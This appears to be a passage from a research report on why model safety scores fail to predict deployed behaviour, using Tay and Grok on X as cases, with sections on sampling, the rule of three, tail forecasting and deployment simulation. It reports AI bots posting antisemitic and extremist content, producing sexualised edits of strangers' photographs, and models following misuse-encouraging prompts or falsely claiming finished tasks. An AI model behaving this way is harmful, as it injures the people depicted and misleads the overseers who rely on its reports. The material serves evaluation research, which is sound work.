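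xAI's safety policy seems to have private use in mind. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company argues that reports from third parties are of limited use for AI products, and contrasts these with social media, where providers rely heavily on users to report new forms of abuse. This is a fair point about a chat that only one person sees. It doesn't apply to Grok's replies on X, which strangers can see and report. X has a separate process for assessing the platform's risks. But according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit that investigates AI products and platforms, X's published risk assessments treat generative AI as a significant source of risk without explicitly mentioning Grok. The public account thus gets little attention in either company's documents, even though the two companies have the same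 owner.

A developer can instead write a card about a whole product. OpenAI's card *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a monitor that checks each finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also explains that it has moved from matching content against a list of forbidden categories towards judging the harm outputs cause in real use. This makes it much clearer what is being tested, although ChatGPT shows its pictures to the person who asked for them and does not post them under a stranger's photograph.

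### Three failures in public

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's Introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that before the release the team had run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. Microsoft also had experience with a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which about 40 million people in China were using. Lee attributed the failure to a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a weakness that the team had overlooked.

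He did not describe the weakness, but reporters found that many of the offensive posts came from people who had told Tay to repeat their words. That feature is almost harmless in a private chat, where users only get their own words back, but on Twitter it published those words under Microsoft's name. The testers probably also behaved differently from the people who later set out to embarrass the company. XiaoIce's good record came from a different public in another country, so it was a poor guide to what Tay would face.

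In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions, DW reported. Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* quotes xAI as blaming an "unauthorized modification". According to the company's statement, someone had bypassed the usual review early on 14 May and changed the bot's system prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. No test of the weights could have revealed this, and even a thorough test of the bot on 13 May would have missed it because the faulty instruction didn't exist yet. The result of a test in place therefore holds only for the version of the bot that was tested, and whoever relies on that result needs to know when someone changes the bot. After the incident, xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring of the bot's answers.

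Two months later, the bot praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and traced the problem to an update in code "upstream" of the bot, which runs before the model receives its input. The update was live for 16 hours. It reactivated old instructions, including instructions to match the tone of the post the bot was answering and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The bot then picked up extremist views from the threads it was reading. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

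That is true in the sense that the weights had not changed, but the model may still have contributed to the outcome. Suppose two models each run with two sets of instructions and produce hateful replies in hostile threads at the following rates.

| | Usual instructions | Instructions to match the thread's tone |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% |
| Model B | 1% | 2% |

Both the new instructions and model A's tendency to follow them contributed to the harm. The instructions added 19 percentage points with model A, but the same mistake would have added one point with model B. A company that uses model A will see the 19-point increase and reasonably blame the instructions. A test with only the usual instructions would have found no difference between the models.

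Evaluators can measure this readiness without using the platform. In the audit reported on the Grok 4.20 card, xAI also tried system prompts that encouraged misuse. Grok 4 cooperated in 16% of these scenarios, Grok 4.1 in 20% and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model generally following system prompts better, which developers want. If so, a mistake like the one in July might do more damage with Grok 4.20 than with its predecessors, even though Grok 4.20 has an excellent refusal score.

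### Comparing the app, the website and the account on X

Comparing the same company's AI on several surfaces at about the same time shows more directly how much the surroundings matter. AI Forensics did this for images in January 2026. It had collected about 20,000 pictures that the Grok bot posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, and about half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. Yet people were still using Grok Imagine, on Grok's own site and app, to make far more explicit pictures and videos, including full nudity and sexual acts. An evaluator who tested only the X account in mid-January would have seen a large improvement and missed the more explicit material.

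The decline on X may not be entirely due to better safeguards, because the limit on image generation for non-paying users began on 9 January. Before then, verified users had made 22% of the pictures, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could explain. If the safeguards had not changed and the verified users had behaved as before, fewer than 10% of their earlier pictures must also have shown minimal clothing. For the overall share to reach 53%, the figure for everyone else would then have to be at least 65%:

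```
0.22 × 10%  +  0.78 × 65%  ≈  53%
```

The two groups seem unlikely to have differed that much, so X had probably changed something else as well, as AI Forensics also suspected. People may also have asked for different things once the scandal was in the news. The evidence about Grok's own site shows that very explicit material was available there, but not how common it was. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok, and most of what it analysed was sexual, but the brief does not explain how it chose them.

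The account on X was safer only in some respects. For *Grok and @grok on X*, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for parents, tried the mobile app, the website and the X account, using test accounts for ages 13 to 17. Its reviewers found that the rules on X were weaker than those in the app and allowed more stereotypes, abuse, conspiracy theories and politicised content, and that replies on X were shorter and less empathetic. These are reviewers' judgements without published rates, so the size of the differences is unknown. Together with the findings on images, they suggest that an evaluator can't pick one surface as the strictest or the most lenient and let it stand for the rest, because the order may depend on the kind of harm.

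In fact-checking, the bot and the model can be compared quantitatively. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that the bot gave inaccurate and conflicting answers in the first days of the conflict. That finding alone can't show whether the fault lay in the model or in something around it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* (2026) investigated this by comparing the bot's verdicts with those of Grok models called directly through the API.

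On a sample of 100 posts, the bot agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. When called directly, the models agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. On these figures, someone who tested Grok through the API would have expected better fact-checks than people on X received.

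Several things could explain the difference between the bot's answers and those from direct calls to the model. The bot has its own instructions and writes short replies. The direct calls may have used other versions of the model, or been made later, when corrections of the original claims were already online. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to call the model directly at the moment the bot answers, with the same instructions and search results, and then change one of these conditions at a time.

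The difference may also be smaller than it first appeared. If each post counts as one observation, a rate near 55% from 100 posts has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures from the same project, based on 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. If that result is for the bot, its shortfall against the humans has shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4. Brunswik's complaint about many judges and few faces also applies here, because the project covered more than 1.5 million requests for fact-checks but its comparison with human fact-checkers used fewer than 200 posts.

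### How much these cases count against model scores

The Tay and Grok cases don't show that a model's refusal score is worthless. xAI's figure of 5 to 7% for Grok 4.1 measures how often the model answered a particular set of written requests, and it may be quite accurate. AI Forensics began collecting pictures of undressed people about five weeks after xAI published the figure, but its finding is about image editing, so it doesn't contradict xAI's. The figure would mislead only a reader who took it to describe everything called Grok.

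The cases also offer very few chances to compare a score with an outcome. Microsoft did not publish scores for Tay. When the Grok bot praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI was about to release Grok 4. Nolan reported that Grok 4 came out without a system card, so outsiders had no published score for it to compare with that month's failure. Only the image scandal followed a detailed card, and that card did not cover images. No developer in these cases measured a kind of behaviour in isolation, published a good result, and then saw the same behaviour go badly wrong in public.

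Scandals are also a selected sample. Suppose 200 AI products go on the market with a passing score and 50 with a failing one, and ten from each group end up in the news for harming someone. The score was quite informative, because 5% of the products that passed caused a scandal, compared with 20% of those that failed. But someone who saw only the news stories would find that half of the products in them had passed, and might decide that the tests are useless. To find out whether real tests are informative, somebody would also have to follow products that never made the news.

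There is a little evidence that refusal scores are related to behaviour in other situations. Of the three models in xAI's automated audit, Grok 4.1 had the worst refusal score and also cooperated with misuse in the most chat scenarios (33%, compared with 19% for Grok 4 and 14% for Grok 4.20). Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and xAI had tested Grok 4's refusals only in English. The audit also tested the models in isolation, so it can't show that the scores predict behaviour on X.

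Private tests could also have found some of the public failures. AI Forensics stressed that people got undressed pictures with simple requests and no tricks. A tester with a photograph of a consenting adult and access to the image editor could have discovered this in an afternoon, without posting anything. The mistake was leaving the editor out of the test. A developer could have caught the July failure by running the whole bot, with the instructions it was about to use, on a few saved threads that contained extremist posts. Tay is a better argument for involving the public, because Microsoft had already tried it on volunteers before strangers worked together to find its weaknesses and broke it.

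### Matching the object to the claim

What an evaluator should test depends on what she wants to claim. If she wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, she should test it with as few protections as possible, because prompts and filters can fail or change. xAI and SpaceXAI do this when they measure dangerous knowledge. The result is a rough upper limit on what the model can do for a user, provided that the testers try hard enough. If she wants to know how often Grok insults people in arguments on X, she should test the bot with its real instructions and real threads. To measure how much harm those insults do, she also needs to study the platform, because the harm depends on who reads them.

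When a test includes more layers, it is harder to tell which one caused a failure, and the result goes out of date sooner. AI Forensics' figure for late December no longer described X two weeks later. An evaluator should therefore record the model version, the instructions, the filters, the tools, the type of account and the date along with the score. xAI's practice of publishing its prompts helps, but the July incident showed that other code can change the instructions that reach the model.

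An outside evaluator usually can't see the prompts, filters or model versions behind a product. She can send the same request to the app, the website and the X account, but if the answers differ, she won't know why, because more than one of these layers may differ between them. A developer can change one layer at a time. After the July failure, xAI found which of the bot's instructions were responsible by removing individual lines and rerunning the bot.

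## Choosing which situations to sample, and how many

An evaluator who has decided to test Grok's account on X still needs situations to test it in. She has to decide whose use the result should describe (the *population*), what counts as one situation (the *unit*) and which list or stream to draw real examples from (the *sampling frame*). She also has to give each example a *weight*, the number of real situations it stands for. Several groups of researchers have made these choices for Grok's public replies, and their choices differed.

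### Population and unit

To define a population, the evaluator has to name a surface, a group of users and a period. Mei and colleagues counted requests to Grok in all languages, but collected only English conversations because they wanted to read them. Their figures on what people want from Grok therefore describe English requests on X from August to November 2025. Defining the population is harder for an unreleased model, because it consists of future use, which a sample of past use can only approximate.

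A single request may be too small a unit to sample on X, because a request often makes little sense without its thread. Mei and colleagues saved at most four posts from each conversation: the one that started the thread, the one directly above the request, the request and Grok's answer. They then had an AI model sort the conversations by type of use. The model often put vague requests under "other", although the researchers could tell what the person wanted after reading the whole thread on X. An evaluator who saved the same four posts as a test case might leave out the information that makes a request harmful.

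Pictures can matter just as much. Fontana and colleagues found that some users attached a photograph of an outfit and asked Grok to put it on the person in another photograph. The text and each picture in such a request may be harmless on their own.

For some purposes, a person is the better unit. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 839 users made the 1,526 requests that produced sexualised images, and nine of those users made a fifth of the requests. If those nine had stopped, the count would have fallen by a fifth without Grok becoming any safer. The evaluator can also count the people depicted. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, lists five degrading or sexual requests that users made under one teenager's post. Grok complied with all of them, so the safeguards failed five times, with one victim.

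### Sampling frames for Grok's public replies

Only the companies that run X and Grok have complete records of these conversations. Outside researchers have to use X's search tools or the page that lists Grok's latest replies. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) released one collection made this way, @GrokSet, for other researchers to use. The table compares it with four other samples.

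| Sample | Period | How the researchers drew it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | 7 March to 28 May 2025 | Searches for Grok's replies, one minute at a time | 169,137 pairs of request and reply |
| Migliarini and colleagues | March to early October 2025 | Searches for Grok's replies, usually up to 300 conversations per six hours | 182,707 threads |
| Mei and colleagues | 15 August to 17 November 2025 | 500 English conversations a day, spread over the hours in proportion to use | 41,735 conversations |
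| Bouchaud | 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 | Posts mentioning Grok, collected on 2 January | 50,000 posts |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March 2026 | The latest twenty or so conversations on Grok's replies page, at random times | 2,039,067 conversations |

Four of the five samples start from Grok's replies, so they leave out every request that Grok ignored. Mei and colleagues found that Grok ignored 38% of requests. This gap matters when testing a new version, which might answer some of them.

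The way researchers draw from a frame also affects the weights. Bobek and colleagues ended up with about 1.4 pairs for each minute of their period. If they took roughly the same number from every minute, a request made at a quiet time was more likely to be selected than one made at a busy time. Suppose one minute has 700 requests and another has 100, and a researcher takes one from each. The request from the busier minute should have a weight of 700 and the other a weight of 100. Without these weights, the sample underrepresents sudden rushes of similar requests, and abuse on social media often comes in rushes. Fontana and colleagues' method has the same weakness, since each visit to the page returned about twenty conversations however busy Grok was. Mei and colleagues largely avoided this problem by collecting more conversations at the hours when people had used Grok most in the previous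 week.

For @GrokSet, Migliarini and colleagues divided each day into four six-hour blocks and searched for Grok's replies in each. From each reply, they worked up the thread to recover the earlier posts. They recovered every message in 89.7% of the threads. In the others, at least one post was no longer available.

The missing posts cause *survivorship bias*: researchers see only the posts that lasted until they collected them. If X removes harmful replies faster than harmless ones, the remaining sample looks too safe:

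```
observed harm rate  =  true harm rate  ×  share of harmful replies still online

─────────────────────────────────────

share of all replies still online
```

An automated screen flagged 366 of Grok's replies in @GrokSet (0.09%) as toxic. Migliarini and colleagues call this a lower bound. If X had already removed nine out of ten toxic replies and hardly any others, the true rate would have been about 0.9%. Mei and colleagues could no longer retrieve 15% of their Grok replies 48 hours after first collecting them.

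@GrokSet covers July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler after a faulty update, yet the screening program found no "identity attacks" in the whole collection. X may have removed the worst posts before the researchers could collect them. The researchers had also halved their sampling rate that month, so the 16 hours of the faulty update could have contributed at most about 600 conversations. The screening program may also have missed some attacks, because it checked for them only in replies that scored very high for general toxicity, and a calmly worded antisemitic remark might not score that high. Nobody can tell from the dataset which explanation is right, but a developer who used it to estimate how often Grok attacks ethnic groups would get zero.

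@GrokSet also shrinks over time. Migliarini and colleagues distribute the posts' ID numbers and leave each user to fetch the text from X, so posts that have since been deleted are missing. This protects the people who deleted them, but gives later researchers a smaller sample.

### What people asked Grok in 2025

Bobek and colleagues had an AI model give each request in their sample one label. Requests for information made up 36.6%, requests to check a claim 17.8%, debate 12.5%, humour 9.9% and requests to explain or translate something 4.4%. Harassment accounted for 0.4%. Image requests, casual chat and a category for everything else together made up the remaining 18.4%. English was the most common language at 48.9%, followed by Spanish at 9.3%. Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic each had between 5% and 7%.

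Most people in the sample (76.8%) made only one request to Grok. Debate made up 10.3% of these requests, compared with 18.6% of requests from people who made more than one. A test that sampled one request per user would therefore contain less debate than one that sampled from all requests.

A test set of 5,000 situations drawn proportionally from this sample would contain about 1,830 requests for information, 890 fact-checks and 20 cases of harassment. Twenty cases are far too few to measure how Grok responds to different kinds of harassment.

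The 0.4% may also leave out much of the abuse that mattered later. The labelling instructions defined harassment as hostile, abusive or threatening language, though one of their examples was a request to make someone bald and obese. They defined image generation as a request to create or modify an image. Each request could have only one label, and a politely worded request to put a woman in a bikini fits the definition of image generation better.

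### When a new feature changes the requests

*Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported on 6 May that users were already replying to women's photographs with "remove her clothes" and that Grok was responding with pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* (Newcombe) added that dozens of users seemed to be making such requests and that Grok refused to make people entirely nude.

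A random sample can easily miss requests made by only dozens of users. Suppose people made 100 of these requests that spring, out of ten million requests of all kinds. Bobek and colleagues' sample would have contained one or two, and a test of 5,000 situations would probably have contained none. According to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, Grok began refusing such requests after Maiberg's report, so the evaluator might also have thought that xAI had fixed the problem.

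In December 2025, xAI introduced new image-editing features for Grok that made it easy to alter a stranger's photograph by replying to it. Designers call something that a product lets its users do an *affordance*. On 3 January, Reuters reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) that the mass digital undressing of people in photographs seemed to have begun only a couple of days earlier. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in the last week of December asked for images. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

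A rough comparison with August shows the size of the change. Grok answered about 4.4 million requests a week that month, and Mei and colleagues classed 12.4% of the English conversations they studied as creative or generative. If that share held in every language, Grok gave about 78,000 creative answers a day, including written jokes and poems. In the nine days The New York Times studied, Grok posted about 490,000 images a day, more than six times as many.

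Something besides the new feature probably contributed, since people had already managed to get such pictures in May. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* mentions both a new feature on X and a trend for AI bikini pictures. Requests and results appear in public, so each one shows other users what they could ask for. A sample of past requests can't include trends that start later.

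The main weakness of sampling from history is that a faithful sample gives each kind of situation its past share, which a new affordance can make almost irrelevant. Suppose Grok complies with 30% of requests to undress someone. If these are one in 10,000 of all requests, they add 0.003 percentage points to the overall harm rate. If they rise to one in ten, they add 3 points, with no change to the model. In February and March 2026, after xAI had restricted images, only 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected contained a picture by Grok. A sample from late December would have been badly out of date by February.

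### What can stand in for missing history

An evaluator testing a new feature can look at *records from similar products*. Websites and apps that undress people in photographs existed long before Grok could do it, and Fontana and colleagues cite studies of 20 such websites and 29 such apps. Many of the websites targeted women, and they offered to put people in sexual positions as well as undress them. An evaluator who had read about them in November 2025 could have tested both kinds of request. A fifth of the abusive requests that Fontana and colleagues later found on X asked to change the pose or camera angle.

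These records show what some people want, but not how many people on X will want it, because visitors to an undressing website went looking for one, while X users come across the photograph and the tool together. Logs of private chats with AI, such as the public WildChat collection, have a similar limit because nobody in them is replying to a stranger.

*Adversarial testers*, people who deliberately try to make the system misbehave, don't need any history of use, so they can start as soon as the feature works. But their results depend on what they think of trying. Only 42.2% of the abusive conversations in Fontana and colleagues' data included a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. In others, users asked for a sexualised costume, sheer fabric, wet skin or larger breasts. Testers who tried only to undress people would have missed more than half the conversations. Even excellent testers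 can't tell how common each request will be, because they choose what to ask.

In a *staged release*, the developer gives the feature to a small group first and studies what they do with it. This is the only one of the three substitutes that yields real requests for the new feature. But the first users may be unusual. Bobek and colleagues warn that their own sample may reflect early experimentation, because it began on the day tagging was introduced. A small trial can also miss something rare. If one edit in 10,000 is abusive, a trial with 5,000 edits has a 61% chance of containing no abuse. A fashion like the one in December may need a large audience to start, so it might not appear until everybody has the feature. Any abuse that does occur during the trial affects real people.

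None of these gives a reliable forecast of the mix of requests. An evaluator can instead calculate how common a kind of request would have to become before the harm was unacceptable:

```
highest tolerable share  =  highest tolerable harm rate / chance of harm per request
```

If Grok complies with 30% of requests of this kind, and the developer will accept harm from them in 0.1% of all answers, they can make up at most 0.33% of all requests, or one in 300. The developer must then judge whether a new button on every photograph could push the share above that, which seems much easier than predicting the share itself. The calculation doesn't help with kinds of request that nobody has tested.

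### The rule of three

Suppose the evaluator runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how high *p* could plausibly be, she looks for the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

```
(1 − p)^n        =  0.05
n × ln(1 − p)    =  ln 0.05  ≈  −3
p                ≈  3 / n         (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
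```

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made 4.6 million images around the turn of the year. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 4,600 of those images would be failures.

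The true number could also be zero, since a clean result at this scale can't distinguish zero from a few thousand. The evaluator would need 13.8 million clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure in 4.6 million images.

The rule also depends on the trials being independent, and test prompts seldom are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that developers often write many versions of one prompt, which tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of trials by the *design effect*:

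```
design effect  =  1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. With 25 versions of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 trials are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 0.34%, or about 15,600 failures in 4.6 million images. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but the correction always raises the limit.

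Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the answers were bad. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, but can't estimate how often users sending these prompts would receive one.

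The grader can also miss failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean trials is 0.125%. This limit applies only to the population that the trials came from. A clean result on spring requests puts no limit on the failure rate for requests that people first made in December.

### Oversampling risky situations

In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides situations into groups (strata) and decides how many to draw from each. Mei and colleagues did this for small groups in their study of Grok. They read 1,002 conversations closely and made sure that every type of use had at least 30 conversations. An evaluator can take far more cases from the risky groups than their share of real use, as long as she then weights the results to match that share.

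Here is an invented example with 3,000 trials of an image editor.

| Kind of request | Share of real use | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a stranger's clothing | 2% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.40% |
| Other edits to a stranger's photograph | 18% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.18% |
| Everything else | 80% | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.00% |

The editor failed in 210 of the 3,000 trials, or 7%. A third of the trials came from a group that makes up only 2% of real requests, so 7% is not an estimate of the failure rate in real use. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real requests gives an estimate of 0.58%.

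The estimate has a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. A simple random sample of 3,000 requests would have included only about 60 from the first group and given a standard error of 0.14 points. Oversampling more than halved the standard error without increasing the sample size. The improvement is larger for the first group alone, where the standard error of the failure rate falls from about 5 percentage points to 1.3.

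The group in the last row may contribute more harm than it appears to. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without harm leave an upper limit of 0.3% on the group's harm rate, and the group makes up 80% of use. It could therefore contribute as much as 0.24 percentage points to the overall harm rate, more than the second group is known to contribute. Evaluators who test only the obviously dangerous requests may overlook this.

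Errors in the weights can matter more than errors in the failure rates. If the true share of the first group is anywhere from 1% to 4%, its contribution to the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.8%, and more trials will not narrow that range. However, the evaluator can replace the weights without running new tests. For example, if requests to change a stranger's clothing rose to 20% of use and the last group's share fell by the same amount, the overall rate would be about 4.2%.

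### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

The rule of three treats all trials without a harmful answer alike, even though one request might have no chance of producing such an answer and another might have one chance in a thousand. Jones and colleagues use this difference to forecast failures in a much larger set of requests than they have tested. They start with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour.

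The method has five steps.

1. Draw a sample of requests, say 1,000, from the same distribution as the requests expected after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one. The evaluator can sample many answers and count the harmful ones. If she only wants the probability of one exact sentence, she can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text.
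3. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for more dangerous requests.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note what share of the sample scored at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to rarer requests, such as the most dangerous one in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail comes to resemble that of the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p* by the same factor.

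Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, the tenth most dangerous has a *p* of 0.01% and the most dangerous has a *p* of 0.1%.

| How rare the request is | −log₁₀ *p* | Elicitation probability *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous 1 in 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| Most dangerous 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| Most dangerous 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| Most dangerous 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

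The value of −log *p* in the second row is three quarters of its value in the first, and the forecast applies the same factor again for each further row. An evaluator who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would probably have seen no failures. But she could tell from the forecast that 100,000 requests will probably include one that causes a failure about one time in fifty, and a user who finds that request can keep trying it.

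Small probabilities also add up across requests. If 1,000 requests each have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Jones and colleagues call this the *aggregate risk* and forecast it from the same line.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could forecast from a small part of the set and check the result against the rest. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for the most dangerous request were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been very large. But the probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average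 errors were all below two percentage points.

A simpler method, which assumed that all the requests' scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the tail. The tail method's lower rate is a considerable advantage in safety work, where underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates.

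Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in them. They correctly predicted three times out of four whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time. An outside evaluator of Grok on X would also have to sample answers, because she can't see the model's probabilities. With 500 answers per request, she would usually record a chance of one in 10,000 as zero, which might leave her too few points to fit a line.

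She would have to check two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the sample reaches far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. With only ten points, chance could also tilt the line noticeably. The second is that the test requests come from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. xAI could have used a forecast in spring 2025 to learn about rarer requests of the kinds people were already making, but not to predict a surge of edits through a feature that didn't yet exist.

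The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, because the researchers had to generate the larger set to check their answers. Going from 3,000 trials to 4.6 million images would be a roughly 1,500-fold increase, slightly outside the tested range.

### The statistical power of red-team tests

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the old one. Whether a test can show this depends on its *statistical power*, the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if one exists. Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used sets of safety prompts, assuming that the old model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the new one 0.5%.

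| Test set | Prompts | Chance of detecting the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight tests reaches 80% power, the usual target, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer who halves the harm rate and tests both models on AdvBench will find no significant difference more than three times out of four. The tests have more power for more common harms, and at a harm rate of 8% half of them reach 80%.

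These figures reflect the size of the tests, not their quality. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for all eight tests, though they measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and meant to catch models that refuse too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

It takes fewer prompts to show that a model's harm rate is low than to show that it is lower than another model's. A model with a true harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. Kaur therefore argues that critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks worthless. The critics have a better case when harms are rarer. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench.

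Kaur also compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This is expected, because most of the real requests were ordinary and the test prompts are meant to look like attacks. Checking whether the test prompts resemble real attacks would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

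For the rarest and gravest harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger sets of prompts, because skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a team of testers gets dangerous instructions out of an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and out of an acceptably safe one in 10%. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much, if the unsafe model produced harm on 0.1% of prompts and the acceptably safe one on 0.05%. A campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the one before.

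To get the 90% in this example, the testers need to try their methods on a model that is known to be capable of giving the dangerous answer. Otherwise, their failure may only show that they aren't very good. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

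## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A developer can turn a good sample of past requests into a test by deleting the old model's answers and having the new model answer instead. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does this with its users' conversations and calls the method *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with the models' behavior after release. Among published safety tests, deployment simulation comes closest to Brunswik's representative design, because it uses a random sample of real situations rather than cases chosen for their difficulty.

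### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a ChatGPT user sent three messages in a conversation, and the random draw picks the second. The evaluator keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it. The new model then writes its own reply. Williams and colleagues draw messages uniformly from recent traffic, so a conversation with many messages is more likely to be picked than a short one.

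In the notation used earlier, the forecast and the rate it tries to predict are:

```
forecast          =  sum over all x of  D_old(x) × h_new(x)
rate in real use  =  sum over all x of  D_new(x) × h_new(x)
```

*x* is a prefix, and *h_new(x)* is the new model's chance of misbehaving when it replies. *D_old* and *D_new* are the mixes of prefixes that people produce with the old and new models. The two rates are equal if people use both models the same way and the new model has the same instructions and tools in the replay as in the product.

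Before estimating any rates, the evaluators run an automated audit of the new replies and add any new kinds of misbehaviour it finds to their list. For each kind on the list, they write instructions for a grader, which is another AI model, and then keep those instructions fixed. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast *prevalence* of that misbehaviour.

The last step, after release, is to run the same graders on the new model's real conversations. The evaluators check whether anything important was missing from the list, whether each known misbehaviour rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were. They can't test a refusal score this way because it isn't a forecast.

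The check can't detect mistakes that the grader makes on both simulated and real replies. If the grader misses half the harassment in each set, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high.

### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they answer. The researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with files attached, and any conversations from company accounts, OpenAI staff, the programming interface or the coding tool Codex.

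They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

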